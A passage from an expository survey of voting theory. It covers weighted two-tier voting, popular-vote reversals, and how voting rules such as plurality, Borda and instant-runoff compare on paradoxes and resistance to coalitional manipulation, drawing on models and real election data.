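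Weaker correlations would not be enough to justify the rule, however. In a country with ten million voters, independent choices move the vote share by only about 0.016 percentage points. The common swing would have to fall below that level before the square-root pattern reappeared, and no plausible decline in conformity would bring it so low. The first half of the reply is stronger, since nobody can say exactly how strong each country's swings will be in fifty years. But proportional weights require only that swings be appreciable and about as large in big countries as in small ones.

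Leech defends the coin flip as representing each voter's right to vote either way, a defence that does not depend on how people actually vote. Gelman and colleagues reply that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes equally. A model in which neighbours tend to agree can treat voters symmetrically and still lead to proportional weights. They accept that weights should ignore passing political circumstances, and note that nobody proposes extra electoral votes for Utah or Massachusetts to compensate for being far from the political centre. But they reject an a priori rule that is wrong on average wherever anyone has checked it.

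### Matching the council to the popular vote

We can also choose weights to make the council's vote follow public opinion as closely as possible, rather than to equalise power. In *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit*, Kirsch and Toth (2021) measure the mismatch by the *democracy deficit*, the average squared difference between the popular margin and the weighted margin in the council. They prefer this to the probability that the council and the public disagree, because a council that votes unanimously when the public is split 51 to 49 misrepresents the minority even though it reaches the popular decision.

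In their model, each proposal gives every district a bias t between −1 and 1, and each voter in the district independently votes yes with probability (1 + t)/2. If the biases of different districts are independent, the best weight for a district is its expected majority. When t is always zero, the model is impartial culture and the best weights follow the square root of population. For any other distribution of t that all districts share, the best weights in large districts are proportional to population. This holds even when the bias is small, provided that the districts are large enough for it to outweigh chance.

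#### A national bias

The weights change again if a national bias affects every district at once. The best weight for a district is then generally a constant, the same for all districts, plus a term proportional to its population. The constant is included because, when districts share a bias, each district's vote is also evidence about opinion in the rest of the country, and a small district's vote is as informative in this respect as a large one's.

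Kirsch and Toth work out a case where the national and local biases each vary uniformly around zero. If the two have the same range and there are M districts, the best weight is proportional to a district's share of the population plus 1/(M + 2). In a union of 27 countries, a member with 18% of the population should have about six times the weight of one with 0.1%. The ratio would be 13 under the square-root rule and 180 under proportional weights. Kirsch and Toth remark that the square-root rule usually favours small groups more than a constant plus a proportional term does, but here it favours them less.

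The Electoral College has the same form, since each state gets two votes for its senators and a number roughly proportional to its population for its representatives. Kirsch and Toth believe they are the first to justify this form theoretically, though their argument does not justify the actual numbers. In the uniform model with 50 states, two votes per state would be the right constant only if the range of the national bias were about 13% of the range of the local biases. A stronger national bias would require a larger constant.

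If the national bias is strong enough, every large district votes the same way, so the council is always unanimous and any positive weights give the same decisions. In some other cases, the best weight for a small district is negative, so its yes vote would count against a proposal. A negative weight may make sense for estimating public opinion from the council's votes, but it would give the district a reason to vote against its own wishes. Weights that minimise the democracy deficit are therefore not necessarily fair to each district's residents.

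#### Voters who influence one another

In *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, also published in 2021, Kirsch and Toth replace the outside bias with influence between voters in the same district. They use the *mean-field model* from physics, which describes how the atoms in a magnet line up. A parameter β sets the strength of this influence, and when β = 0, the votes are independent coin flips.

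Suppose first that districts do not influence one another. If β is below 1, influence between voters multiplies the variance of a district's margin by about 1/(1 − β). With β = 0.75, the typical majority doubles in districts of every size, so the square-root rule still holds. If β is above 1, agreement spreads through the whole district, so the typical majority is a fixed share of the population. The best weights are then proportional to population, provided β is the same everywhere. The square-root rule can therefore hold even when voters influence each other. It fails when that influence, or a shared influence on all of them, shifts a whole district's vote by an appreciable percentage.

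If weak positive influence also crosses district borders, a district's best weight is a constant plus a term proportional to the square root of its population. If the influence is strong and positive everywhere, the council is again unanimous and any positive weights will do. When two hostile groups of districts almost always vote against each other, only the difference between the groups' total weights matters.

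The method can give very different weights to districts of equal size. For example, two independent districts might each have a million voters. If people in the first vote by coin flip, the expected majority there is about 800. If the typical majority in the second is 10% of the voters, its expected majority is about 100,000, so the method gives the second district 125 times the weight of the first. Equalising voting power would also favour the second district, because a single vote there is much less likely to be decisive. But a constitution that gave more weight to districts whose voters agree would be hard to defend to the residents of a divided district.

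Two papers from 2025 propose ways to estimate β from past votes, assuming that voters influence each other only within districts. Ballesteros, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters*, choose the β for which the model's average squared margin equals the observed one. Their estimate converges on the true value as the number of observed votes grows, but the computation required grows exponentially with the population. Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth (2025), in *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure*, avoid this by using approximations for large populations, but their method gives no exact estimate when β is very close to 1.

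This exception could matter a good deal, because ordinary election margins correspond to values of β just above the dividing line. In a large district where the two sides are typically ten percentage points apart, for example, the model implies a β of about 1.003. However, above that line the model also predicts majorities of nearly the same size in every vote, whereas the size of real majorities varies. A swing that varies from one vote to the next, as in the collective-bias model, seems to describe elections better.

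#### Weights that maximise welfare

If the aim is to make citizens as well off as possible, a district's weight should equal its citizens' expected net gain from the outcome its representative votes for. When everyone has the same stake and districts are independent, this gain is again the expected majority. If the citizens of one district have twice as much at stake on average as those of another with the same expected majority, their district should have twice the weight.

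Barberà and Jackson (2006) describe each country as a collection of blocs whose members think alike. If blocs are the same size everywhere, a country with four times the population has four times as many blocs, and its typical majority is twice as large. The best weights are then proportional to the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocs, larger countries have larger blocs, and the best weights are proportional to population. The evidence on majorities is much closer to the second case.

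Sascha Kurz, Nicola Maaser and Stefan Napel (2017) return to the aim of equal influence, but let the council choose from a range of policies instead of voting yes or no. They too arrive at the square-root rule when all citizens' preferences are independent draws from one distribution. Once preferences differ systematically between countries, weights proportional to population soon become fair. The choice between the two rules depends much more on how opinion varies within and between districts than on whether we care about power, welfare or faithful representation.

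### When the winner of most districts loses the popular vote

The side with fewer votes can win even when the weights are fair. In a country with three districts of 100 voters each, a party that wins two districts by 51 to 49 and loses the third by 80 to 20 wins the election with 122 of the 300 votes.

To find how often such reversals happen under impartial culture, suppose there are many equal districts. Each district's margin, divided by its standard deviation, is approximately a standard normal variable Z. The district contributes Z to the popular margin and the sign of Z, either +1 or −1, to the council margin. Both have variance 1, and the average of Z times its sign is the average of |Z|, which is √(2/π). This is therefore the correlation between the two contributions, and also between the national totals. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have opposite signs with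 probability arccos(ρ)/π, so the chance of a reversal is

arccos(√(2/π))/π ≈ 20.6%.

In 1948, Kenneth May studied the probability that the candidate with the most votes loses because the other candidate wins more districts. Marc Feix, Dominique Lepelley, Vincent Merlin and Jean-Louis Rouet (2004) compared several models with equal districts and found that, in an evenly divided electorate, the chance of such a reversal quickly approaches 20% as the number of districts grows. With only three districts, the chance is already 16.2%.

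The derivation works for any independent district margins with a normal distribution centred on zero, not just those produced by coin flips, even if the margins amount to 10% of the vote instead of a fraction of 1%. Swings confined to individual districts therefore leave the 20.6% figure unchanged, although they invalidate the square-root rule. Other distributions change the figure only moderately. If every district's vote share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the correlation is √3/2 and the chance of a reversal is exactly one in six.

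#### A national lean

A lean shared by all districts has a much larger effect. The table gives the chance of a reversal when a million voters are split into many equal districts and each voter independently supports A with the stated probability.

| Probability of supporting A | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.6% |
| 0.5005 | 14.2% |
| 0.501 | 4.8% |
| 0.5015 | 0.8% |
| 0.502 | 0.07% |

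Reversals become rare once the expected national margin is a few times larger than its standard deviation, which is √N votes for N voters, because A then almost certainly wins both the popular vote and more than half the districts. Reversals are also rare when the lean is uncertain. If the common probability of supporting A is 50% give or take 3 percentage points, it will seldom be close enough to 50% for a reversal to be likely, and the overall chance of one among a million voters is about 0.4%.

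This model leaves out political geography. Suppose there are 100 districts whose leans vary independently and symmetrically, by about 10 percentage points in either direction. If A wins 50.5% of the national vote, A has about a 25% chance of losing the council. That chance falls to about 9% at 51% of the vote and about 0.4% at 52%. Lasting differences between districts therefore make reversals possible at margins that would rule them out if all districts were alike, but only in close elections.

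#### Supporters in the wrong places

In all these examples, reversals are equally likely to hurt either side when the parties have equal support. An uneven spread of supporters removes this symmetry. Suppose A has 65% of the vote in 40 districts and 45% in the other 60. A then has 53% of the national vote but loses by 60 districts to 40. If opinion shifts by the same amount in every district, A needs more than 58% of the national vote to win, because it must gain more than 5 points to pass 50% in the districts where it is weaker. Every result between 50% and 58% is a reversal against A, and no result is a reversal against B.

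In general, reversals under a uniform swing depend on the gap between a party's national share and its share in the middle district when districts are ordered by its support. If that gap is only one percentage point, and the popular vote is equally likely to favour either side with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 13% of elections are reversals, all against the same party.

Something like this happened to the Democrats in the 1940s and 1950s. They won southern states by huge majorities, and the votes they didn't need to carry a state gained them nothing. When Gelman, Katz and King weight states by population, they find a clear bias against the Democrats in those years. They find little bias when they count actual votes, because turnout in the South was low. The bias faded as Republicans began to win southern states, and no reversal occurred in that period.

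The winner of the popular vote lost the U.S. presidency in 1876, 1888 and 2000. Samuel Tilden lost in 1876 with 51% of the vote to Rutherford Hayes's 48%, after a commission awarded Hayes the disputed electors from three states. Grover Cleveland lost in 1888 despite a lead of about 110,000 votes, less than 1% of the total. In 2000 Al Gore led by about half a percentage point and lost. Gore won New York with over 60% of the vote and could have won the election if some of those supporters had lived elsewhere, though George W. Bush also had a large surplus in Texas.

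Gelman, Katz and King modeled elections up to 2000 and concluded that reversals were plausible only if the popular vote was extremely close, and that a candidate with more than 51% of the two-party vote would almost surely win. In 2016 Hillary Clinton received 51.1% of the two-party vote and lost to Donald Trump. Her loss suggests that their 51% threshold was too low, though one exception does not refute a claim about probabilities.

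Using presidential elections between 1836 and 2016, Michael Geruso, Dean Spears and Ishaana Talesara (2022) estimate that about 40% of elections with a popular margin below one percentage point would end in a reversal. This figure has stayed stable even though the parties, the states and the groups allowed to vote have changed. Only about one presidential election in eight has been that close. Under the coin-flip model, nearly every large election is that close and 20.6% end in a reversal, so the model's rate matches neither the overall frequency of reversals in the United States nor their frequency in close contests.

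## Comparing voting rules under equal and tilted preferences

With three or more candidates, voting rules can elect different winners from the same rankings. Under impartial culture, in 3.7% of large three-candidate elections that have a Condorcet winner, plurality voting elects the candidate who would lose every head-to-head contest. Under many rules, some group of voters can almost always get a result it prefers by misreporting its rankings. A slight tilt towards one ranking removes most of the paradoxes and makes it possible to compare how well the rules resist manipulation, which is not possible under impartial culture.

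Four rules matter most here:

- Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places.
- Borda gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, and elects the candidate with the most points.
- Instant-runoff repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places, counting each ballot for its highest remaining candidate, until one candidate is left.
- Maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the best.

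Plurality and Borda are *positional rules*, which award points based only on a candidate's rank on each ballot. With three candidates, a positional rule gives one point for first place, λ points for second and none for third, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. Plurality has λ = 0, Borda is equivalent to λ = 1/2, and λ = 1 gives the veto rule, which elects the candidate ranked last by the fewest voters.

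### Winners that a majority rejects

Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the Borda count, objected to plurality with an example of 21 voters. One voter ranks the candidates ABC, seven rank them ACB, seven BCA and six CBA. A wins under plurality with 8 first places to B's 7 and C's 6, but B and C each beat A head-to-head by 13 to 8. C also beats B by 13 to 8, so the majority ranking is the reverse of the plurality ranking.

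The Borda rule can never elect a *Condorcet loser*, a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. A candidate's Borda score equals their total votes across all their head-to-head contests. A Condorcet loser gets less than half the votes in each contest, so their score is below average. According to Gehrlein and Lepelley, every other positional rule for three candidates can elect one.

Condorcet replied with an example in which Borda's rule fails too. Among 81 voters, Pierre beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jacques by 60 to 21. But Paul has 39 first places and 31 second places, while Pierre has 31 first and 39 second. If a first place earns 1 point, a second place λ points and a third place none, Pierre outscores Paul only if 31 + 39λ > 39 + 31λ, which requires λ > 1. Every positional rule that gives more points for first place than for second therefore elects Paul.

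To find out how often all positional rules elect the same candidate, we need to check only plurality and veto. Scores change linearly with λ, so a candidate who leads under both rules also leads under every rule in between. Merlin, Tataru and Valognes (2000), in *On the likelihood of Condorcet’s profiles*, calculated that in a large electorate under IC, all positional rules agree on one winner 53.5% of the time. That winner is also the Condorcet winner in 49.9% of all elections, another candidate is the Condorcet winner in 1.8%, and there is no Condorcet winner in 1.7%.

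Plurality alone fails to elect an existing Condorcet winner much more often, in 22.2% of all elections, or about a quarter of those that have one. Borda fails to elect an existing Condorcet winner in almost 10%, the lowest rate of any positional rule.

The next table compares IC with IAC for large electorates and three candidates. The first three rows count only elections with a Condorcet winner.

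| Outcome | IC | IAC |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality elects the Condorcet loser | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Plurality reverses the whole majority ranking | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| All positional rules agree against the Condorcet winner | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| No-show paradox, instant-runoff | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| No-show paradox, Borda elimination | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| No-show paradox, veto elimination | 16.2% | 4.3% |

The third row has 2.0% instead of 1.8% because Merlin and colleagues' figure is a share of all elections. Gehrlein and Lepelley quote it as a share of elections with a Condorcet winner, but the tabulated probabilities add up only if it is a share of all elections.

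A *no-show paradox* occurs when some voters would get a result they prefer by not voting. The last two rows cover variants of instant-runoff that eliminate the candidate with the lowest Borda score or, in veto elimination, the one with the most last places. In the IC column, veto elimination is about three times as prone to the paradox as instant-runoff, but in the IAC column the two are almost equal. The choice of model can therefore affect a comparison between rules as much as it affects the figure for a single rule.

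IC also doesn't always give the higher probability. If second place is worth 0.7 points, the chance of electing a Condorcet loser is 0.46% under IC and 0.61% under IAC. This slightly weakens Gehrlein and Lepelley's inference that an outcome rare under IC must be rarer in practice.

Under IC, the party with the most members can also lose most or all of the votes on individual issues. Suppose two parties take opposite sides on three questions, each voter decides each question by a fair coin flip, and voters belong to the party they agree with more often. In an electorate of five, three voters might each side with the Left on two questions, a different pair for each voter, while the other two side with the Right on all three. The Left then has a majority of members but loses every vote by 3 to 2. Gehrlein and Lepelley calculate that in a large electorate the majority party loses all three votes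 1.0% of the time and at least two of them 22.9% of the time.

#### What a tilt does to these figures

In the perturbed culture, each voter adopts a reference ranking with probability θ and a random ranking otherwise. This gives the candidate at the top of the reference ranking an advantage in first-place votes, Borda points and every head-to-head contest. For any θ above zero, a large electorate therefore almost always elects this candidate under plurality, Borda, instant-runoff and Maximin. The candidate is also the Condorcet winner, so the values in the first three rows of the table fall to zero.

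Veto is an exception. The reference ranking puts only one candidate last, so all the others, including the favourite, receive equally few last places on average. Veto therefore elects the favourite only half the time with three candidates and a third of the time with four, however large the electorate and however strong the tilt, short of unanimity.

Tilts in other directions can make paradoxes almost certain. Suppose a tenth of the voters draw their rankings in the proportions of Borda's 21-voter example and the rest draw theirs uniformly. On average, A leads B by about half a percentage point in first-place votes but loses head-to-head to each rival by 2.4 points. With a million voters, plurality almost always elects A, the Condorcet loser.

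### Extra voters who help the candidate they like least

Under instant-runoff, adding voters who rank a losing candidate last can sometimes make that candidate win. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (McCune and Wilson, 2024) calls an election where this is possible a *negative participation paradox*.

In the 2023 election for Ward 8 of the Minneapolis city council, the last three candidates were Soren Stevenson with 3,640 first places, Andrea Jenkins with 3,591 and Terry White with 668. White was eliminated, and Jenkins beat Stevenson by 3,894 to 3,856. If another 3,000 voters had ranked White first, Jenkins second and Stevenson last, White would have had 3,668 first places and Jenkins would have been eliminated instead. Stevenson would then have beaten White by 5,070 to 4,680, so the added voters would have changed the winner from their second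 choice to their last.

With three candidates, a simple test shows whether the paradox can occur. Let A be the candidate with the most first places, B the instant-runoff winner and C the remaining candidate. A and B must be different candidates. New voters with the ranking CBA must then lift C above B in first places, but not so far that C beats A in the final round. This is possible if A's first places exceed twice the number of voters with the ranking BCA. Under IC, both quantities are about a third of the electorate, so small random differences decide which is larger. A's first places are larger more often than not, because A is by definition the candidate with the most.

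The paradox occurs in 15.8% of large elections under IC, nearly three times as often as the no-show paradox. McCune and Wilson also calculated its frequency under IAC and searched for it in 361 real instant-runoff elections from the United States, Scotland and the American Psychological Association. When an election had more than three candidates, they ran the count until three were left. Many real voters rank only one or two candidates, so the table also includes models that allow this.

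| | Paradox, all elections | Paradox, when instant-runoff and plurality winners differ |
|---|---|---|
| IC, full rankings | 15.8% | 64.5% |
| IC, partial rankings allowed | 14.4% | 67.3% |
| IAC, full rankings | 7.3% | 59.2% |
| IAC, partial rankings allowed | 7.3% | 62.6% |
| Real ballots | 3.3% | 46.2% |
| Real ballots, rankings completed | 6.4% | 56.1% |

The real rate of 3.3% represents 12 elections. For the last row, McCune and Wilson filled in the partial ballots in the same proportions as the complete ballots with the same first choice, which raised the number to 23. Filling in ballots can also change the winner, as it would have in the 2022 race for mayor of Corvallis, Oregon. Maughan had the most first-place votes and beat Struthers 9,893 to 9,859 in the final round. With completed ballots, Struthers would have won and the election would have shown the paradox.

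The paradox is more common under IC than in real elections mostly because instant-runoff and plurality disagree more often under IC. They elect different candidates in 24.5% of elections under IC and 12.3% under IAC, but did so in only 7.2% of the real elections. When they disagree, the paradox is common in both models and in the real elections, although the real figure is based on only 26 elections. In a perturbed culture with a large electorate, the two rules almost never disagree, so this paradox, like the others, almost never occurs.

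The same 361 elections contain only two documented no-show paradoxes. McCune and Wilson attribute the difference to the weaker requirements of the negative participation paradox. A no-show paradox can occur only if the weakest of the three candidates has at least a sixth of the first-place votes, but negative participation has no such minimum because any number of hypothetical supporters can be added. The Minneapolis contest had 7,899 voters, and the paradox would have required between 2,924 and 3,389 more with a particular ranking. McCune and Wilson doubt that so many people with that ranking had stayed at home, and they do not judge instant-runoff by this paradox.

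### Manipulation under impartial culture

The comparisons so far assume that every voter reports a true ranking. An election is open to *coalitional manipulation* if voters who prefer some losing candidate to the winner could make that candidate win by changing their ballots while everyone else votes honestly. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every non-dictatorial rule that allows any of three or more candidates to win can be manipulated in some profile, even by a single voter. Rules can still differ in how often they are open to manipulation.

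This definition favours the manipulators by assuming that they know how everyone will vote, that they coordinate perfectly, and that nobody responds. Durand points out that a manipulable election can also cause regret afterwards, when honest voters realise that they could have obtained a better result.

Under IC, the chance that a group of voters can manipulate a plurality election tends to one as the electorate grows. In a large four-candidate election, for example, the winner has about 25% of the first places, but about 50% of the voters prefer any given rival to the winner. If they all vote for that rival, the rival wins easily. The chance of manipulation also tends to one under Borda, Maximin and many other rules, so it can't be used to rank them in large elections under IC.

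In *Statistical Manipulatability of Social Choice Functions*, Kim and Roush (1996) studied voting rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. For three candidates under IC, they proved that the largest share of profiles in which such a rule can resist manipulation by every coalition approaches a limit strictly between zero and one as the number of voters grows.

Limiting the size of the coalition does not distinguish the rules much better. Durand cites a 2023 result by Xia that, for many standard rules under IC with n voters, the chance that a coalition of at most B voters can succeed is of order B/√n, up to a maximum of order one. With a million voters, a coalition of ten can rarely succeed, while a coalition of several thousand usually can. This rate is the same for all these rules, so we can't use it to tell which of them is safer.

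### Thresholds in the perturbed culture

Durand compares the rules in the perturbed culture instead. Let A be the candidate at the top of the reference ranking and m the number of candidates. Under plurality, A expects a share of first places equal to

θ + (1 − θ)/m,

from the voters who adopt the reference ranking and a fair share of the rest. A voter prefers a given rival B to A only after drawing a random ranking, and then half the time. The would-be manipulators therefore make up

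(1 − θ)/2

of the electorate. If they all vote for B, they succeed when their share is larger than A's. Setting the two equal gives the threshold

θ = (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

With four candidates, the threshold is θ = 1/5. At θ = 0.1, A has 32.5% of the first places and 45% of voters prefer B to A, so manipulation succeeds. At θ = 0.3, A has 47.5% of the first places and only 35% of voters prefer B to A, so it fails.

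These are expected shares, but random variation matters less as the electorate grows, as it does for head-to-head margins. In a large electorate, B's supporters therefore almost always have enough votes below the threshold and almost never do above it, although the electorate must be larger when θ is near the threshold. At θ = 0.19, the would-be manipulators lead A by 1.25 percentage points on average. The standard deviation of that lead is 2.8 points with 1,000 voters, so the outcome is uncertain, but 0.28 points with 100,000, so they almost always lead. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* proves that the probability approaches its limit exponentially fast on either side of the threshold. Exactly at the threshold, simulations suggest a limit below one that rises with the number of candidates, presumably because with more rivals it is more likely that one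 group is large enough.

IC is the case θ = 0, which is below every positive threshold. This is why so many rules look equally bad under it. The table gives Durand's thresholds for several rules, and the rules with the lowest thresholds are the most resistant. It includes the two-round system, which holds a runoff between the two candidates with the most first places, and Bucklin, which elects the candidate with the best median rank.

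| Rule | Threshold for m candidates | Three candidates | Four candidates | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0 | 1/17 | 0.149 |
| Maximin | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 0.143 |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 1/7 | 1/5 | 0.286 |
| Bucklin | (m − 2)/(2m − 2) | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.444 |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 1/4 | 2/5 | 0.727 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

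Since a voter prefers A to any given rival with probability (1 + θ)/2, we can also express the thresholds as A's share of the vote against each rival. With four candidates and a large electorate, A is safe from manipulation if that share is more than 53% under the two-round system, 57% under Maximin, 60% under plurality or 70% under Borda.

The reasons differ by rule. To defeat A in a two-round election, B's supporters must keep A out of the runoff, because A would beat B there. They have to put both B and a third candidate ahead of A in the first round, which takes many more votes than putting B alone ahead of A.

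Under Maximin, the manipulators cannot change the contest between A and B, because they already prefer B, but they can all rank some third candidate C above A, whatever they think of C. A's support against C then comes only from voters who prefer A to both B and C, a share of θ + (1 − θ)/3. If this is smaller than the (1 − θ)/2 who prefer B to A, then A's worst result is worse than B's, and the manipulators can make B win. This happens when θ < 1/7, for any number of candidates.

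Under Borda, the manipulators put B first and A last. Among n voters, A keeps an advantage of θn points from the direct contest with B. Each of the m − 2 other candidates lets the manipulators offset (1 − θ)n/3 points of that advantage. Adding candidates therefore makes Borda steadily easier to manipulate, even if none of them can win.

Veto has a threshold of one because the reference ranking does not stop voters from ranking A last. Under IC, B's supporters make up half the electorate, and they need last-place votes from exactly half the electorate, spread over the other candidates, to leave B with the fewest last places. Chance therefore decides whether they have enough. In the perturbed culture, the reference ranking already puts one of those other candidates last, so B's supporters need fewer votes and have a surplus. If another candidate would beat A in an honest vote, A's supporters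 can manipulate in the same way. The limiting probability of manipulation is below one under exact IC but equals one for every θ between zero and one, so a tilt makes veto more vulnerable.

#### Rules that share a threshold

Durand finds that several rules that look quite different have the same threshold. Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Young, which like Maximin always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, also have the same threshold as Maximin, 1/7. Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny and Dodgson all have a threshold of (m − 2)/(4m − 5) for m candidates, which is 2/11 for four.

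No rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can have a threshold above 1/4. When θ exceeds 1/4, the share of voters who prefer A to both members of any pair of rivals, θ + (1 − θ)/3, is more than half. A therefore still beats every rival, and remains the Condorcet winner, whatever B's supporters report. Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if one exists and the Borda winner otherwise, has a threshold of exactly 1/4, so it is among the most vulnerable of these rules.

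### Why instant-runoff has a threshold of zero

In each round, instant-runoff removes the candidate with the fewest first places. That candidate can't have more than the average number, so a candidate who is above average in every possible round is never eliminated. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* calls a candidate A a *super Condorcet winner* if, in every group of k candidates that includes A (where k is two or more), more than 1/k of the voters rank A first within that group. The condition for groups of two is the ordinary definition of a Condorcet winner, and larger groups add further requirements, such as more than a third of the voters in every group of three.

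Manipulators cannot remove this protection. If they want B to win, B must still be in the race when A drops out. They all prefer B to A, so their honest ballots don't count towards A's total in any round that includes B. However they change their ballots, A keeps the first places it had under honest voting and stays above the average.

In the perturbed culture, A's expected share within a group of k candidates is θ + (1 − θ)/k, which exceeds 1/k for every θ above zero. In a large electorate, A is therefore almost always a super Condorcet winner, so the threshold for θ is zero. The same argument applies to several variants of instant-runoff that elect a Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

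Under plurality, by contrast, A is safe only if A's first-place supporters outnumber everyone who prefers B to A. With ten candidates and θ = 0.02, A has only 11.8% of the first places against a potential coalition of 49%. Under instant-runoff, A is safe in a large electorate because 11.8% exceeds the average of 10%, and A's share also exceeds the average in every smaller group of candidates. Actual shares in a small electorate can still differ from these expected ones. Under exact IC, every candidate's expected share is only the average, and the chance of manipulating instant-runoff appears to approach a limit between zero and one as the electorate grows. Lepelley and Valognes have proved this for three candidates.

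### Tests on film ratings and real ballots

Durand tested the predictions on two collections of preferences with 3 to 11 candidates. In the Netflix data, films are the candidates and the people who rated them are the voters. There are 2,243 Netflix profiles, each with 1,000 to 91,880 voters. The FairVote data come from 162 political elections with 1,560 to 299,107 voters. Durand broke tied ratings and completed partial ballots at random, repeatedly for each profile, which produced 11,215 Netflix profiles and 10,044 FairVote profiles. The repeated versions are not independent elections, so the FairVote results are still based on 162 elections.

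| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff cannot be manipulated | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| A super Condorcet winner exists | 94.1% | 96.2% |

Among the profiles in which instant-runoff resists manipulation, 98% in the Netflix data and over 99% in the FairVote data have a super Condorcet winner. This supports the proposed mechanism as well as the prediction, since instant-runoff could have resisted manipulation for some other reason. In the Netflix data, fewer than 12% of profiles are manipulable under instant-runoff for every number of candidates.

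Durand compared how the other rules rank by threshold with how they rank by observed rate. With five candidates, the two rankings agree closely in both collections, even though the FairVote elections are much harder to manipulate overall. Rules with the same threshold also have similar rates. In profiles with at least five candidates, rates differ by less than half a percentage point within the Maximin group and within the Baldwin group, apart from some Dodgson profiles that the software could not classify.

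The number of candidates matters roughly as the formulas predict. With three candidates, the two-round system is identical to instant-runoff and therefore equally safe, but it becomes more vulnerable as candidates are added. Its threshold reaches Maximin's at nine candidates. In the Netflix data, its rate overtakes Maximin's between seven and eight.

Durand did not fit θ to either collection, so the thresholds predict which rule is more vulnerable, but not how often anyone could manipulate it in a particular city or country. They rank the rules correctly because most of these profiles have one candidate who is stronger than the rest, and the rules differ in how much of an advantage that candidate needs.

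The predictions are worse for rules that depend on lower ranks:

- Bucklin is more manipulable than predicted with three candidates and less so with larger numbers.
- Coombs, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the most last places, is consistently more manipulable than predicted.
- Veto and the Kim–Roush rule, which removes every candidate with more than the average number of last places, have almost identical rates in the data despite different thresholds. With few candidates, both are less manipulable than predicted.

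Durand attributes these errors to the shape of the perturbed culture. It gives A extra first places, but A is still ranked last as often as every other candidate except the one at the bottom of the reference ranking, who is ranked last more often. It also gives extra second places to the candidate who is second in the reference ranking, which distorts Bucklin's medians. A strong candidate in a real election is probably ranked last less often than most rivals. The Mallows model, in which rankings become less likely the further they are from a central one, has this property and may suit these rules better, but it is harder to analyse.

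The case for instant-runoff also depends on the kind of tilt. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) compares 22 voting systems and finds instant-runoff and its variants generally the most resistant to manipulation. This finding seems not to hold when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the candidates can be placed on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. Suppose 40 voters rank Left, Centre, Right and 35 rank Right, Centre, Left. Another 25 put Centre first, of whom 13 prefer Left to Right. Centre would beat either rival head to head but has too few first places to be a super Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff eliminates Centre and elects Left by 53 to 47. If 20 of Right's supporters had put Centre first instead, Right would have been eliminated and Centre would have beaten Left by 60 to 40, which all of Right's supporters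 prefer.

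## Real elections and the case for an unrealistic benchmark

Of 1,936 ranked-choice elections in the United States, Scotland and Australia, only 16 lacked a Condorcet winner. If the voters had followed impartial culture (IC), roughly a third of the elections would have lacked one. Defenders of IC argue that a false model can still provide an upper limit on how often paradoxes occur and a way to compare voting rules on equal terms. They also argue that people should judge a constitution without knowing anyone's opinions.

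### How often a Condorcet winner is missing

Todd and Volić (2026) compiled these counts in *BallotRank* while testing a new voting rule. The table's last column gives the IC figure for a large electorate with the average number of candidates, so it is only a rough guide.

| Elections | Average candidates | Average voters | No Condorcet winner | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) | 25% |
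| Scotland, 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) | 37% |
| Australia, 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 | 32% |

Cycles may still occur in Australian elections, even though none appeared in the 328 studied. If the true rate were 0.9%, a sample of that size would still contain no cycles about one time in twenty.

Both American exceptions were close. In the 2021 election for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis city council, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. About 8,900 ballots were still active, and if that many voters had chosen by coin flip, the margins would have had a standard deviation of about 94 votes. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the three margins were 46, 299 and 557 votes, and coin flips would have given a standard deviation of about 150. Cycles seem to occur when an electorate is nearly evenly split on several pairs of candidates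 at once, which is the condition IC imposes on every election.

Small online polls come closer to the model. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free internet voting service and found that 26% had no Condorcet winner. The polls with a winner averaged nine options and only 33 ballots, so tied contests probably explain many of the cases without one. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, counted only cycles and found them in 17% of nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Under IC, cycles become more common as voters are added. A tilt in preferences would produce the decline Myers found, although larger polls may also differ in their subjects and number of options.

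Older surveys of the evidence gave a much higher rate. A 2014 review by Adrian Van Deemen covered 37 studies of 265 elections, large and small, and counted 25 cycles, or 9.4%. Its closeness to Guilbaud's 8.77% is a coincidence, because the elections had different numbers of voters and alternatives, and researchers are more likely to write up an election with a cycle than one without. Van Deemen concluded that the practical importance of cycles was unsettled. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) attribute this largely to a lack of reliable data.

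### Rankings that nobody recorded

Most elections don't ask voters for rankings, and Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley point out in *On the model dependence of majority preference relations* (2002) that virtually no voting procedure or survey records a complete ranking for each voter. Researchers have to infer the rankings from ratings, partial ballots or lists of approved candidates. Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues develop statistical methods for doing this in *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006).

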